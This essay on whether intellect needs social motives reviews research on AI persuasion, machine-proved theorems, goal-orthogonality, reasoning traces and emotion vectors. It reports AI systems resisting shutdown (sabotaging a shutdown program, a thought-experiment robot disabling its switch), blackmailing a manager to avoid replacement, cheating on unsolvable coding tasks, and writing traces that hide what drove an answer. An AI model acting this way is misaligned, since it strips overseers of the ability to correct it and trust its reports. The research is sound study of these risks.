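In 2024 Thomas Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that arguments can weaken belief in conspiracy theories. They asked about 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. The language model GPT-4 then argued against those reasons in three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average and had not recovered two months later. These results count against the view, held by many researchers, that conspiracy theories serve their believers' social or emotional needs and that evidence therefore would not change their minds.

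In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested other explanations, such as that people might have trusted a machine because it seemed neutral, or enjoyed having a patient listener. In two further experiments with 2,193 people, they changed one feature of the conversation at a time. They told some people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the conversation to others as a debate. They also told the AI to inform and not persuade, roughly halved the length of its answers, and replaced the conversation with a single message. None of these changes made much difference. The effect shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without using evidence or arguments.

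Most of the altered versions in the first experiment had only about 130 participants, which was enough to detect a change that halved the effect but too few to rule out a small contribution from trust or friendliness. A single message also worked, which suggests that people do not need a discussion to benefit from an argument, though each message was written to answer the reasons one person had given.

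These results fit Mercier and Sperber's view that people judge others' arguments fairly well. They are harder to reconcile with the idea that people reason mostly to protect their existing beliefs. But the participants had volunteered for a paid survey and agreed to describe their evidence to a stranger, so they may be more open to argument than someone whose friends all share the theory.

### Out-arguing champion debaters

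Political opinions can also change in response to information. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported on conversations about 707 political issues between 76,977 people in Britain and 19 language models. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with facts and evidence. But the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so people were responding to what looked like evidence, whether or not it was true.

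Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the conversations moved opinion by these amounts:

- **4.7 points** when the persuader was an ordinary member of the public.
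- **7.2 points** when the persuader had done well in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.
- **8.3 points** when the persuader was an elite debater. These included four world champions, who had been paid to prepare.
- **About 13 points** when the persuader was an AI.

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters typed about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its advantage seems to have come mostly from how much it could say rather than from special insight into the person.

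Among people who had opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. This is much more persuasion than Haidt expected from this kind of conversation. However, the debaters had chosen the policies they thought they could argue for best, so the experiment is weaker evidence about subjects such as abortion, on which people have strong moral intuitions.

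Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether an AI could raise real money for Save the Children through conversation. It was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. Conversation can evidently affect what people do as well as what they say. But most people already think it is good to help children, so the donors may have needed only a reason to give to this charity now.

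### Looking for a new final goal

None of these researchers set out to detect a new final goal, and all their results can be explained without one. Rachels's argument begins from the idea that causing suffering without a good reason is wrong. Few students would have denied this the week before the class. If they bought fewer burgers after the class, they may have been acting on a concern they already had.

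Lindauer and colleagues came closest to a direct test by questioning people after they had decided how much to give. People who had read the argument gave more than those who had seen no appeal, but they did not report clearly more sympathy for poor children, closeness to them, or responsibility for helping them. This suggests that the argument changed what people did about their concern without strengthening it. But people who had seen no appeal also reported a good deal of sympathy, so there may have been little room for it to grow.

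In the first experiment on meat, 37 per cent of the students who had discussed it agreed that they should feel guilty if they ate factory-farmed animals, compared with 25 per cent of the others. This sounds more like a change in their values, but a student might decide she ought to feel guilty without caring any more about pigs, or might feel guilty because she had learned that farms treat them worse than she thought.

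It is not always clear what counts as a new goal. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern*, discusses the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi, who urged people to extend their concern for those close to them to people farther away. The contest-winning argument similarly moves from the reader's own child to a stranger's. If a mother comes to want the stranger's child to be able to see, for the child's own sake, she has a new final goal, though it grew out of an older one. Williams would say she had reasoned from what she already cared about, Singer would say reason had widened her concern, and both could be right.

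Researchers could look for such a change by watching what people do next. Someone who wants a thing for its own sake tends to look for other ways to get it. A student who had come to care about pigs might stop buying leather, or be disappointed to learn that her new diet had spared no animals. A student who only wanted to keep a pledge or fit in with her class would have no reason for either. Researchers cannot tell these students apart from the campus receipts, because both would buy the cheese sandwich.

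Individual conversions are no easier to interpret. The primatologist Jane Goodall said she became a vegetarian after reading Singer's *Animal Liberation*. But by the time the book came out in 1975, she had lived among chimpanzees on and off for about fifteen years and already cared about animals.

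## Do reasoning machines show that intellect can work without social motives?

Researchers cannot observe human intellect by itself, because everyone who reasons has a body and grew up among other people. Language models may bring them closer to doing so, since the models have no hormones or childhood, yet in the autumn of 2026 they helped prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. What we can conclude about intellect from this depends on what went into the models and how much people contributed to the proofs.

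### Where could a goal enter?

Developers usually train a language model in three stages:

1. **Prediction.** The program reads human writing and gives every possible next word a probability. If it gave the actual next word a probability of p, its error is −ln(p), which is 1.39 when p is 1/4 and 0.69 when p is 1/2. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the program to make the error smaller.
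2. **Feedback on answers.** People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second program learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the answers it scores highly more likely.
3. **Reward for checked solutions.** The model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check. Training then makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely.

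The first stage doesn't reward any outcome in the world. To predict the next line of a ransom note, a model has to keep track of what the kidnapper wants, but a novelist can do that without wanting a ransom. The second stage comes closest to a social motive, since it favours whatever pleases the judges. The third favours persistence, along with any trick that fools the checker. After training, a user's request adds an aim that may last for only one conversation.

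The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that training a model with reward does not necessarily make it want reward, because reward only strengthens whatever the model was doing beforehand. If a model has goals, they may differ from what its developers rewarded, just as the aims of people who use contraception differ from what evolution favoured.

### Who chose the problems?

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with Claude, the company's language model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs, as Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved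 math's most famous problem*.

*AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge chose the problem, which had attracted him since he was a student. In a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge writes that he planned to combine two very different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and that he guided the search to a real setting that resembled it. Claude then made dozens of suggestions that astonished him. One concerned a chain of constructions called theta lifts, which had to imitate a step that works for functions but has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. For a sum of length X, Claude proposed a chain of length √X.

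Marcus (2026) concludes in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have found the proof on its own. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that this proof, unlike other recent results, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise.

Months earlier, Claude had tried and failed to settle the hypothesis, but the attempt led to a different new theorem, which Anthropic describes as an "unintended byproduct" of the request. A search for one proof can turn up another theorem even if the searcher has no interest in it, so the result need not reflect curiosity, though we might explain it that way in a person.

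People contributed much less to each of the results that OpenAI released in October. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and posted manuscripts on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of the 372 were fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6 per cent of those the model attempted. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, so the model could do more than find single cases that break a rule. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. But the company published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the other prompts contained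 hints.

The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, complaining that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, finds this funny and imagines the mathematician G. H. Hardy making the same complaint to Ramanujan, who sent him pages of unrequested formulas. The objection is weak, since mathematicians rarely wait to be asked. But Ramanujan wanted to find his formulas, whereas here the wish for an answer belonged to OpenAI and to the mathematicians who had posed the problems.

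Earlier human ideas can matter even when a machine finds the proof. An internal Anthropic model proved that several well-studied problems, such as finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, have faster algorithms than many computer scientists had thought possible. Two researchers simplified and strengthened the proof, but they say they did not come up with it. One of them reports having tried exactly the model's approach with a doctoral student years earlier, without success, and argues that the model could find the proof only because of such work.

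The October manuscripts are therefore better evidence of what a machine can do alone than the more famous Riemann proof. They count heavily against the strongest form of the dependence claim, that abstract thought is impossible without feeling or a living body. A defender could say that the models only infer and lack the awareness that reasoning requires. Even so, models without bodies have now done work that people used to regard as the highest form of human reasoning.

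The implications for people are less clear. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out in *Human Values Are Contingent* that a robot arm works without the blood that a human arm needs. Similarly, a person who lost all feeling might be unable to do mathematics that a machine does without feeling.

### Learning from social beings

The models learned mathematics from the writing of people who wanted praise, salaries and the company of other mathematicians. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. According to Quanta Magazine, the mathematician Tim Gowers said the model had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", though he did not think any human should get credit for the solution.

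This is a good reason to deny that the machines worked everything out for themselves, but a weaker reason to think they needed social motives. A hermit can learn geometry from Euclid without sharing Euclid's reasons for writing. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero became stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. People still had to give it the rules and reward it for winning, and chess is far narrower than mathematics, but its success shows that some difficult thinking does not have to come from a social source.

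Training may have given the models something that works like a social motive, such as a tendency to please, in which case they would be a poor example of intellect without one. The most likely source is the second stage of training, which uses human ratings, but not every model goes through it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model called R1-Zero, which went straight from predicting text to rewards for checked solutions. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16 to 71 per cent. Its skill at mathematics evidently did not come from human ratings, though it may still have picked up some human habits from the text.

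The machines fit the formation claim fairly well, since they learned abstract reasoning, or something that produces the same proofs, from what earlier generations wrote. But a child learns from far less text than a language model does, so we cannot infer that children depend on teaching to the same extent.

Another reply is that people set the machines' aims. This is true of every result above, and Hume would have expected it, since a program that proves whatever theorem people give it closely fits his description of reason. But that fit does not show that he was right about people, because nobody built these models to choose their own goals.

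### Work without an answer key

Results in mathematics may also overstate the machines' general reasoning ability, because a computer can check a proof. Kai Williams suggests that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

There is a small sign of this in mathematics. In its proof about faster algorithms, the Anthropic model invented parts that it could have cited from earlier work and left out many citations. The proof was also hard for non-experts to read. The two researchers who wrote it up had to repair these faults, none of which makes a proof invalid.

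If models do turn out to be poor at open-ended work, someone who agrees with Damasio might say that they lack the feelings a researcher uses to judge which idea is worth another month. A simpler explanation is their training. The third stage works only where a computer can distinguish good answers from bad ones, so models get much less practice at judging a half-finished project. If they improve at open-ended work when developers find better ways to score it, they probably lacked feedback, but the case for feeling will look stronger if they stay poor at it however good the feedback becomes.

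### No instincts, so no danger?

If intellect does not set goals, the goals a clever machine has matter a great deal. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that we have little to fear. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and use knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. Animals want to survive because natural selection built that goal into their nervous systems. Machines never went through natural selection, so they have no survival instinct or urge to dominate, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals we give them. Zador and LeCun add that intelligence and dominance are only loosely linked even among clever animals. Orangutans, for example, live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate without a clear hierarchy.

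This argument shows that a machine can lack a survival instinct, but not that every machine will. A model trained on human writing could acquire one without selection, from the many stories in which characters fight to stay alive. The last step also assumes that developers can give a machine exactly the goal they have in mind, whereas training only rewards behaviour.

In an online debate with both men in 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell raised a different objection, that a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver a coffee, with success scored as 1 and failure as 0, and there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables it. Disabling the switch is therefore the better plan, even though the robot has no fear of death and no instincts,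 because staying on is an instrumental goal, a means of delivering the coffee.

LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to stay on once the coffee arrived, and that a designer would have to be very stupid to leave out a safeguard. If a safeguard imposes a penalty of 0.2 for disabling the switch, that plan is worth only 0.8 and the robot leaves the switch alone. But the penalty would not stop it from locking its owner out of the kitchen, and a more capable robot would find more plans that the designer had overlooked.

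In 2025, the research group Palisade reported that some OpenAI language models, while working on a set of mathematics problems, sabotaged a program that was about to shut them down. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then found that models allowed the shutdown once the instructions made clear that it took priority over the problems. This behavior looks much more like that of Russell's robot than that of an animal afraid of dying. It also gives LeCun some support, because in this case a clear instruction was enough to stop the models from resisting.

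### Any goal at all

The philosopher Nick Bostrom starts from nearly the same premise as Zador and LeCun but is far more worried. His *orthogonality thesis*, from 2012, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so the thesis does not require the Humean theory of motivation. Bostrom could agree with a Kantian that a brilliant planner who cared only about paperclips would be irrational, because this kind of irrationality would not make it worse at planning.

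Yudkowsky and Soares defend a similar view in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, using an imaginary machine that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes. Suppose somebody urges it to adopt human emotions because it would then be happy. The machine correctly predicts that it would be glad of the change afterwards, but also that it would make fewer cubes, so it declines. Similarly, you would presumably refuse a pill that made you care only about titanium cubes, even if you knew you would be grateful afterwards.

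The example relies on the assumption that a mind judges a new goal by the goals it already has. Bernard Williams made much the same assumption about Owen Wingrave, and a rationalist will reject it in both cases. But to refute the orthogonality thesis, she would have to show that nobody could build the cube machine, not just argue that it reasons badly about what to want.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to curiosity. They accept that any capable mind must investigate things, but they think it could do so by working out what information is worth. Suppose a machine notices an odd patch of soil. Digging uses 1 unit of resources, and past experience suggests a one in a hundred chance of finding something worth 200. Digging brings in 2 units on average, so the machine digs, without any delight in discovery. They claim only that human curiosity is one method among several, not that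 every AI will work this way. That seems right, and it weakens any argument that a machine capable of great discoveries must share the motives of human discoverers.

### From any goal to a search for power

The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. It does not by itself make a dangerous machine likely, since a machine that could have any goal could have a kind one. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares need further steps:

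1. Training will not reliably give a machine the goals that its developers intend.
2. For almost any final goal, it helps to stay in operation, keep the same goal and gain resources.
3. A sufficiently capable machine will act accordingly, and people will not be able to stop it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human kindness depended on accidents of history. Our ancestors had to predict one another, and each could use her own brain as a model of somebody else's. Imitating other people's feelings led her to feel some of them herself, which they think is roughly why we wince when someone drops a rock on his toe. An AI does not start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about people from the outside and could predict their pain perfectly without being bothered by it. *Human Values Are Contingent* also responds to the suggestion that we could raise an AI like a child, arguing that human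 culture shaped human values by acting on human brains and that the same upbringing would affect a different kind of mind differently.

In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised a related argument, that a trained machine will probably have bad goals because there are so many more bad goals than good ones. They wrote that, by the same logic, trained networks should nearly always fail on new data, since most of the possible networks that fit the training data would. In practice, trained networks usually do well. The number of possibilities is therefore a poor guide to which one training will find. The argument from kindness is better than the counting argument because it rests on a particular mechanism that machines lack, but it doesn't rule out machines coming to care about people by some other route.

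In a 2024 paper, *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined the second step by asking what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. He found that it would lean towards keeping its desires, leaving less to chance and having more choices later. He found no such tendency towards most of the other things on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the result gives at best weak support for expecting a catastrophe. Russell's coffee robot is still a sound example, but the rule it is supposed to illustrate seems to apply less widely.

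Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 that the whole argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The orthogonality thesis is plausible if intelligence means skill at finding ways to achieve goals. But a machine able to outwit humanity at everything would need intelligence in a wider sense, which would include the ability to think about its own goals. Bostrom could reply that the machine might think about its goals and still endorse them. Korsgaard and the Humeans disagree about whether it would then be making a mistake, and a machine's success at mathematics does not help to settle that disagreement.

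Kai Williams recalls that Bostrom once imagined a machine that was asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turned the solar system into computing equipment to do it. Nothing of the kind happened in 2026, when Claude worked on a mathematician's request with the computers that Anthropic gave it. This is only weak evidence against Bostrom, because his machine cared about the proof above everything else and could take whatever it needed.

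### Mothers and babies

If intellect does not bring kindness, developers might try to add it separately. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed this at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He said we should try to build something like maternal instincts into AI, but admitted that he did not know how.

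Hinton also argued that an AI with such instincts would not want to lose them, because it would not want us to die. The titanium machine would keep making cubes for the same reason: it would not want to lose its goal. If a capable mind protects its goals, a machine that truly cared about people would go on caring. The tendency that worries Bostrom would then work in our favour, provided we got the goal right the first time.

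The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that mothers care for their babies because of biological mechanisms, including hormones such as oxytocin, that computers lack. He may well be right if he means that machines cannot have a mother's feelings. But the voles that grew up without working oxytocin receptors still raised their pups, so even among mammals care does not depend on one chemical pathway. Hinton also needs only a machine that reliably acts for people's good, whatever it feels. Still, nobody knows how to produce such behaviour without the biology, and Thagard's objection is strong as a warning about that.

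Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, disagreed with Hinton for a different reason. At the same conference, she told CNN that he had framed the problem wrongly, and she called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. A baby controls its mother only in a narrow sense, since it can get milk by crying but does not decide where the family lives. If a machine looked after adults this way, they might be safe and well fed but have very little say in their own lives. Mothers also favour their own young, so somebody would have to decide which people the machine treated as its children.

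LeCun responded that Hinton's idea was a simplified version of his own. He proposes building machines that can pursue only the objectives people give them, within fixed limits that include empathy and submission to humans. He compared these limits to the instincts of animals. He had argued with Zador that machines were safe because they lacked instincts, but he now seems to think that a safe machine needs some.

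Steven Byrnes has the most detailed plan of this kind. He expects future AI to learn much as a brain does, from reward signals, and thinks it would be ruthless unless its designers chose the right signals. He therefore wants to work out how the steering circuits in the human brain produce compassion and the desire for approval, and then build something similar into the machine's reward signals. Concern for particular people could then develop from the resulting drives, as he thinks it does in a child.

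Copying the human drives would mean copying their faults. According to Byrnes, the drive that leads one person to help a suffering friend can lead another to look away, and the desire for approval can make people cruel in a cruel community. Engineers could try to leave these faults out, but they would then be relying on a design that evolution never tested. They cannot yet copy the human drives either, because neuroscientists have not fully traced the brain circuits behind them.

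## Should a language model's reasoning be described in human terms?

Engineers who tried to build compassion into a machine could not tell whether they had succeeded just by seeing it behave kindly, and reasoning raises the same problem. Suppose a language model reads the argument that changed the student's diet and concludes, as she did, that people should not buy meat from factory farms. Someone who says that it "reasons like a human" could mean that it gives the answers people give, that it reaches them by the same process, or that it has the same motives. Even people can be alike in one of these ways but not another, since two students may give up meat after the same class for different reasons.

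### The same answers

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared five language models with 867 people from an earlier study. The models and the people read about a doctor who either stayed silent about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper, then rated the doctor's character and possible motives from 1 to 6. The models' average character ratings rose and fell with people's across the four versions of the story, although four averages are a small basis for comparison.

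The motives were another matter. The table gives the change in average rating when the doctor spoke up instead of staying silent, with the human figures taken from the smaller of two samples:

| | Good character | Sense of duty | Wish to help others | Wish to harm a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.23 | +2.55 | −0.01 | +0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.12 | +1.74 | +1.74 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | +2.27 | +3.62 | +2.60 | −0.15 |
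| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.21 | +4.95 | +2.15 | +0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.62 | +0.62 | +0.65 | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.61 | +3.93 | +3.52 | −0.38 |

People thought a doctor who spoke up was dutiful, but no kinder and a little more spiteful than one who stayed silent. Every model rated the doctor who spoke up as kinder. People also thought less of a doctor they suspected of spite, and this link was weaker in four of the five models.

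These ratings measure the motives that models attribute to a doctor, not what motives, if any, the models themselves have. The models may even judge the doctor more fairly than people do. But a hospital that used a model to predict how staff would regard a whistleblower would get their overall verdict roughly right and miss their suspicion of the whistleblower's motives.

*MOTIVEBENCH* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models on 600 questions about why a character acted as they did or what they would do next. The right answer was the one people agreed on. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 81 per cent, while the people who checked the questions agreed with the intended answers 93 per cent of the time. Models had particular trouble with motives involving love and belonging. Telling them to reason step by step lowered most scores, and GPT-4o's fell to 76 per cent. Yong and colleagues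 think this instruction made the models look for the most logical answer, whereas people rely more on the situation and their intuition.

The gap exists partly because the researchers used strong models to sort questions by difficulty and made sure to keep some hard ones. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. People can also do worse after deliberating. In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler reported that students who analysed why they liked various jams agreed less with expert tasters than students who only rated the jams.

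### Do the written steps do the work?

Many models now write text called a *reasoning trace* before their final answer. It often reads like someone thinking aloud, with words like "hmm" and "wait". DeepSeek R1's developers highlighted an "aha moment" in one trace, as though the model had suddenly understood something.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that it is a mistake to read a language model's reasoning traces as thought. A person who says "aha" is usually reporting a change that has already happened in her mind, whereas writing "aha" changes a model only by giving it one more word to take into account. They claim that a user cannot rely on the trace to lead to the answer by steps that make sense. They leave aside whether models reason as humans do, which they consider hard to pin down.

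Their best evidence comes from mazes. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch as follows:

1. A standard search program solved 500,000 mazes and recorded each square it considered on the way. These records served as the traces.
2. One model learned from the mazes, the traces and the solutions. A second learned from the mazes and solutions alone.
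3. For a third model, the researchers shuffled the traces, so that each maze came with the record of a search through some other maze.
4. All three models then tried 1,000 new mazes, and a checking program tested whether each trace described a valid search.

The model trained without traces solved 10 per cent of the mazes, and the model trained on correct traces solved 80 per cent. The model trained on shuffled traces solved 83 per cent, although none of its traces fitted the maze it was solving. After further training that rewarded only correct solutions, this model solved 99.5 per cent, and its traces were still nonsense.

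If a pupil copied out the working for somebody else's problem before answering her own, and did better for it, nobody would call the copied lines her reasoning. They would also fail Boghossian's test, since they neither support her answer nor are her reason for it. Unrelated working may help a language model because the model does a limited amount of computation for each word it writes, so writing more gives it more computation before it answers. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a trace works like an addition to the user's question that happens to make a good answer more likely.

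This shows that a trace can help without meaning anything, but not that the traces of large models are meaningless. The third model was trained on traces that contained no useful information, so it could not rely on their content. When the model trained on correct traces solved a familiar kind of maze, its trace was valid 98 per cent of the time. The link between correct solutions and valid traces was weaker on harder problems. In a related test with less training data, only about half of the correct solutions to the hardest mazes came with a valid trace. Kambhampati's group has found similar results with somewhat larger models already trained on ordinary text, but these were still far smaller than the leading models.

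Other experiments suggest that the content of a trace can affect the model's answer. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut traces short or inserted mistakes into them, which often changed the answer on some tasks but rarely on others. In 2025 the research group METR gave models hints that required a complicated calculation to use, and the models nearly always did the calculation in the trace, where a reader could see it. A trace is probably most informative when the model can't solve the problem without one.

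A result from Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, is harder to interpret. Models played an employee who repeatedly chose whether to work or shirk, while a computer program played an employer who chose whether to inspect. The researchers tested three models with and without asking them to predict the employer's choice before making their own, and all three earned more points when asked. GPT-4.1's average rose from 18.5 points a round to 27.8, about as good as people's. Gemini's rose from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were less accurate than random guesses would have been. The extra step clearly changed how Gemini played, but it can't have helped by giving Gemini accurate predictions of the employer's choices.

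A model's reasoning traces can mislead readers. Kambhampati and colleagues report an experiment in which seeing a trace, or a summary of one, made people more likely to accept a wrong answer.

### An answer chosen in advance

People often settle on a conclusion and then look for reasons, and models seem to do something similar. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured option A. They counted it as motivated reasoning when the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer. They focused on reasoning traces that never mentioned the hint and presented the answer as if the model had worked it out independently.

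They then trained a *probe*, a program that looks for patterns in a model's internal activity. Before the model had written any of its trace, the probe could predict whether the model would switch, and it was about as accurate as a second language model that had read the whole trace. Once the trace was complete, the probe was more accurate than the second model.

This resembles Haidt's picture of moral judgement. People can also be unaware of what influenced them. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. A model that leaves the hint out of its explanation is therefore not especially unlike a person.

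The probe does not prove that the model had already decided, because a choice can be predictable before it is made. Your friends may be able to predict that you will give in to your boss before you have thought about it. The word "motivated" also goes beyond the evidence. The people in Ditto's saliva test had an obvious reason to want their bad result to be wrong, but nothing in this experiment shows that a model wanted option A. Treating an expert's opinion as evidence is sensible, but the model should have mentioned it.

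### Emotion vectors

A more direct way to look for motives is to examine what goes on inside a model and then interfere with it. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of them worked at Anthropic. They began with 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless", and found a pattern for each:

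1. Claude wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion, about a character who felt it. The stories could not use the word itself.
2. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity on these stories as long lists of numbers, and averaged the lists for each emotion.
3. From each average they subtracted the average for all the emotions, which left what was distinctive about that one.
4. They also removed patterns that were common in unemotional text. The result was an *emotion vector*.

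The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user wrote cheerfully that a painkiller had worked and asked for more, the "terrified" vector was more active if the dose was dangerous than if it was safe.

To test whether the vectors affect preferences, the researchers asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, then used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (−0.74).

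The researchers then added a vector to the model's activity while it read about certain activities, which is called *steering*. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, the chance of winning against an opponent rated d points lower is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

If Claude had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, steering with "blissful" would make it choose the steered one about 77 per cent of the time, and steering with "hostile" about 15 per cent. The added vector was half as large as the model's typical internal activity, so these figures measure the effect of a very strong pattern rather than its usual effect.

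Much weaker steering, at a twentieth of typical activity, changed behaviour dramatically. In one test, an AI assistant at an invented company learned from emails that another system was about to replace it and that the manager in charge was having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him in 22 per cent of trials. Steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72 per cent, and steering towards "calm" lowered it to zero. The team also set programming tasks that no honest solution could complete. Cheating rose from about 5 per cent with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70 per cent with strong steering towards it. In one such case, the model's written reasoning showed no sign of desperation, so a trace can also omit this kind of influence.

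Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns functional emotions and do not claim that Claude feels anything. They also looked for a lasting emotional state and did not find one, though they acknowledge that their methods could have missed it. Someone who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the vectors followed whichever emotion mattered for the next few words, whether it belonged to Claude, the user or a character in a story. The model can look back at earlier text, so it may keep track of a mood without being in one. The need for company in Dulac's mice, by contrast, built up over days whatever else the animals were doing.

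In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust compares "emotion" with "memory". We say that a laptop has memory, meaning that it stores information, without supposing that it experiences remembering. She concludes that something like emotion can exist without feeling. That follows only if we define emotion by what it does, and many people would say that feeling is essential to it. Anthropic suggests more modestly that it may sometimes be useful to reason about models as if they had emotions. The steering results support this, since an engineer who thought of the model as desperate would have predicted the cheating.

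### The character and its author

If Claude has goals, it is unclear whether they belong to the underlying program or to a character it produces. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model is like an author. It learns to imitate a huge range of characters by learning to predict text, and further training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to describe the Assistant in human terms, even if it is a mistake to describe the underlying program that way, just as we can discuss what Hamlet wants without thinking that the play wants anything.

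The view of Marks and colleagues explains some strange results. When researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code, it also began to express a desire to harm people. The two have little technical connection, but a person who slips security flaws into someone's code is probably malicious, and the training may have made the Assistant more like such a person. When the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, the model did not become generally malicious. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising him for playing a bully in a school play.

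The view also explains why Claude wrote about "our ancestors" when asked why humans crave sugar, and why a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Evidence from inside the models supports the view too. A pattern of activity that marks the Assistant is present before a model is trained as an assistant, and at that stage the pattern seems to represent helpful human professionals.

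Language models make some mistakes that don't suit any human character, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 when they can solve advanced mathematics problems. Marks and colleagues answer that an author who doesn't know a fact cannot write a character who does. This is reasonable, but it makes their view harder to test, because almost any non-human behaviour could count as bad writing.

Researchers are unsure whether the Assistant character is the only source of a language model's goals. In one experiment, a user's message said that a coin toss would decide whether Claude got a task it likes or one it strongly dislikes, and the model had to continue the message. It wrote the result that led to the liked task 88 per cent of the time and the other result 1 per cent of the time. The model had shown no such bias before it was trained as an assistant. Since the model was writing as the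 user, either the Assistant's preferences affected what it wrote for the user, or the preferences belonged to something other than the Assistant.

Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities. At one extreme, the program is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes and could one day stop. At the other, the program has no aims of its own, just as the laws of physics have none. In between, training might produce a simple mechanism that switches between characters. If a company rewards a model for keeping users talking, for example, the model could learn to change character whenever a user seems bored. The whole system would then pursue attention even though none of its characters wanted it. They think much more reward training could make goals outside the character more likely, but they had not noticed their view becoming less useful during 2025.

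### If a goal is whatever predicts behaviour

Philosophers called *interpretationists* would find some of this searching unnecessary. Daniel Dennett, the best known of them, held that a system has beliefs and goals if attributing them to it reliably predicts what it does. A person who doesn't know how a chess program works can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win. On this view, if "Claude wants to finish the task" predicts when Claude will cheat, it is true in much the same sense as it would be of a person.

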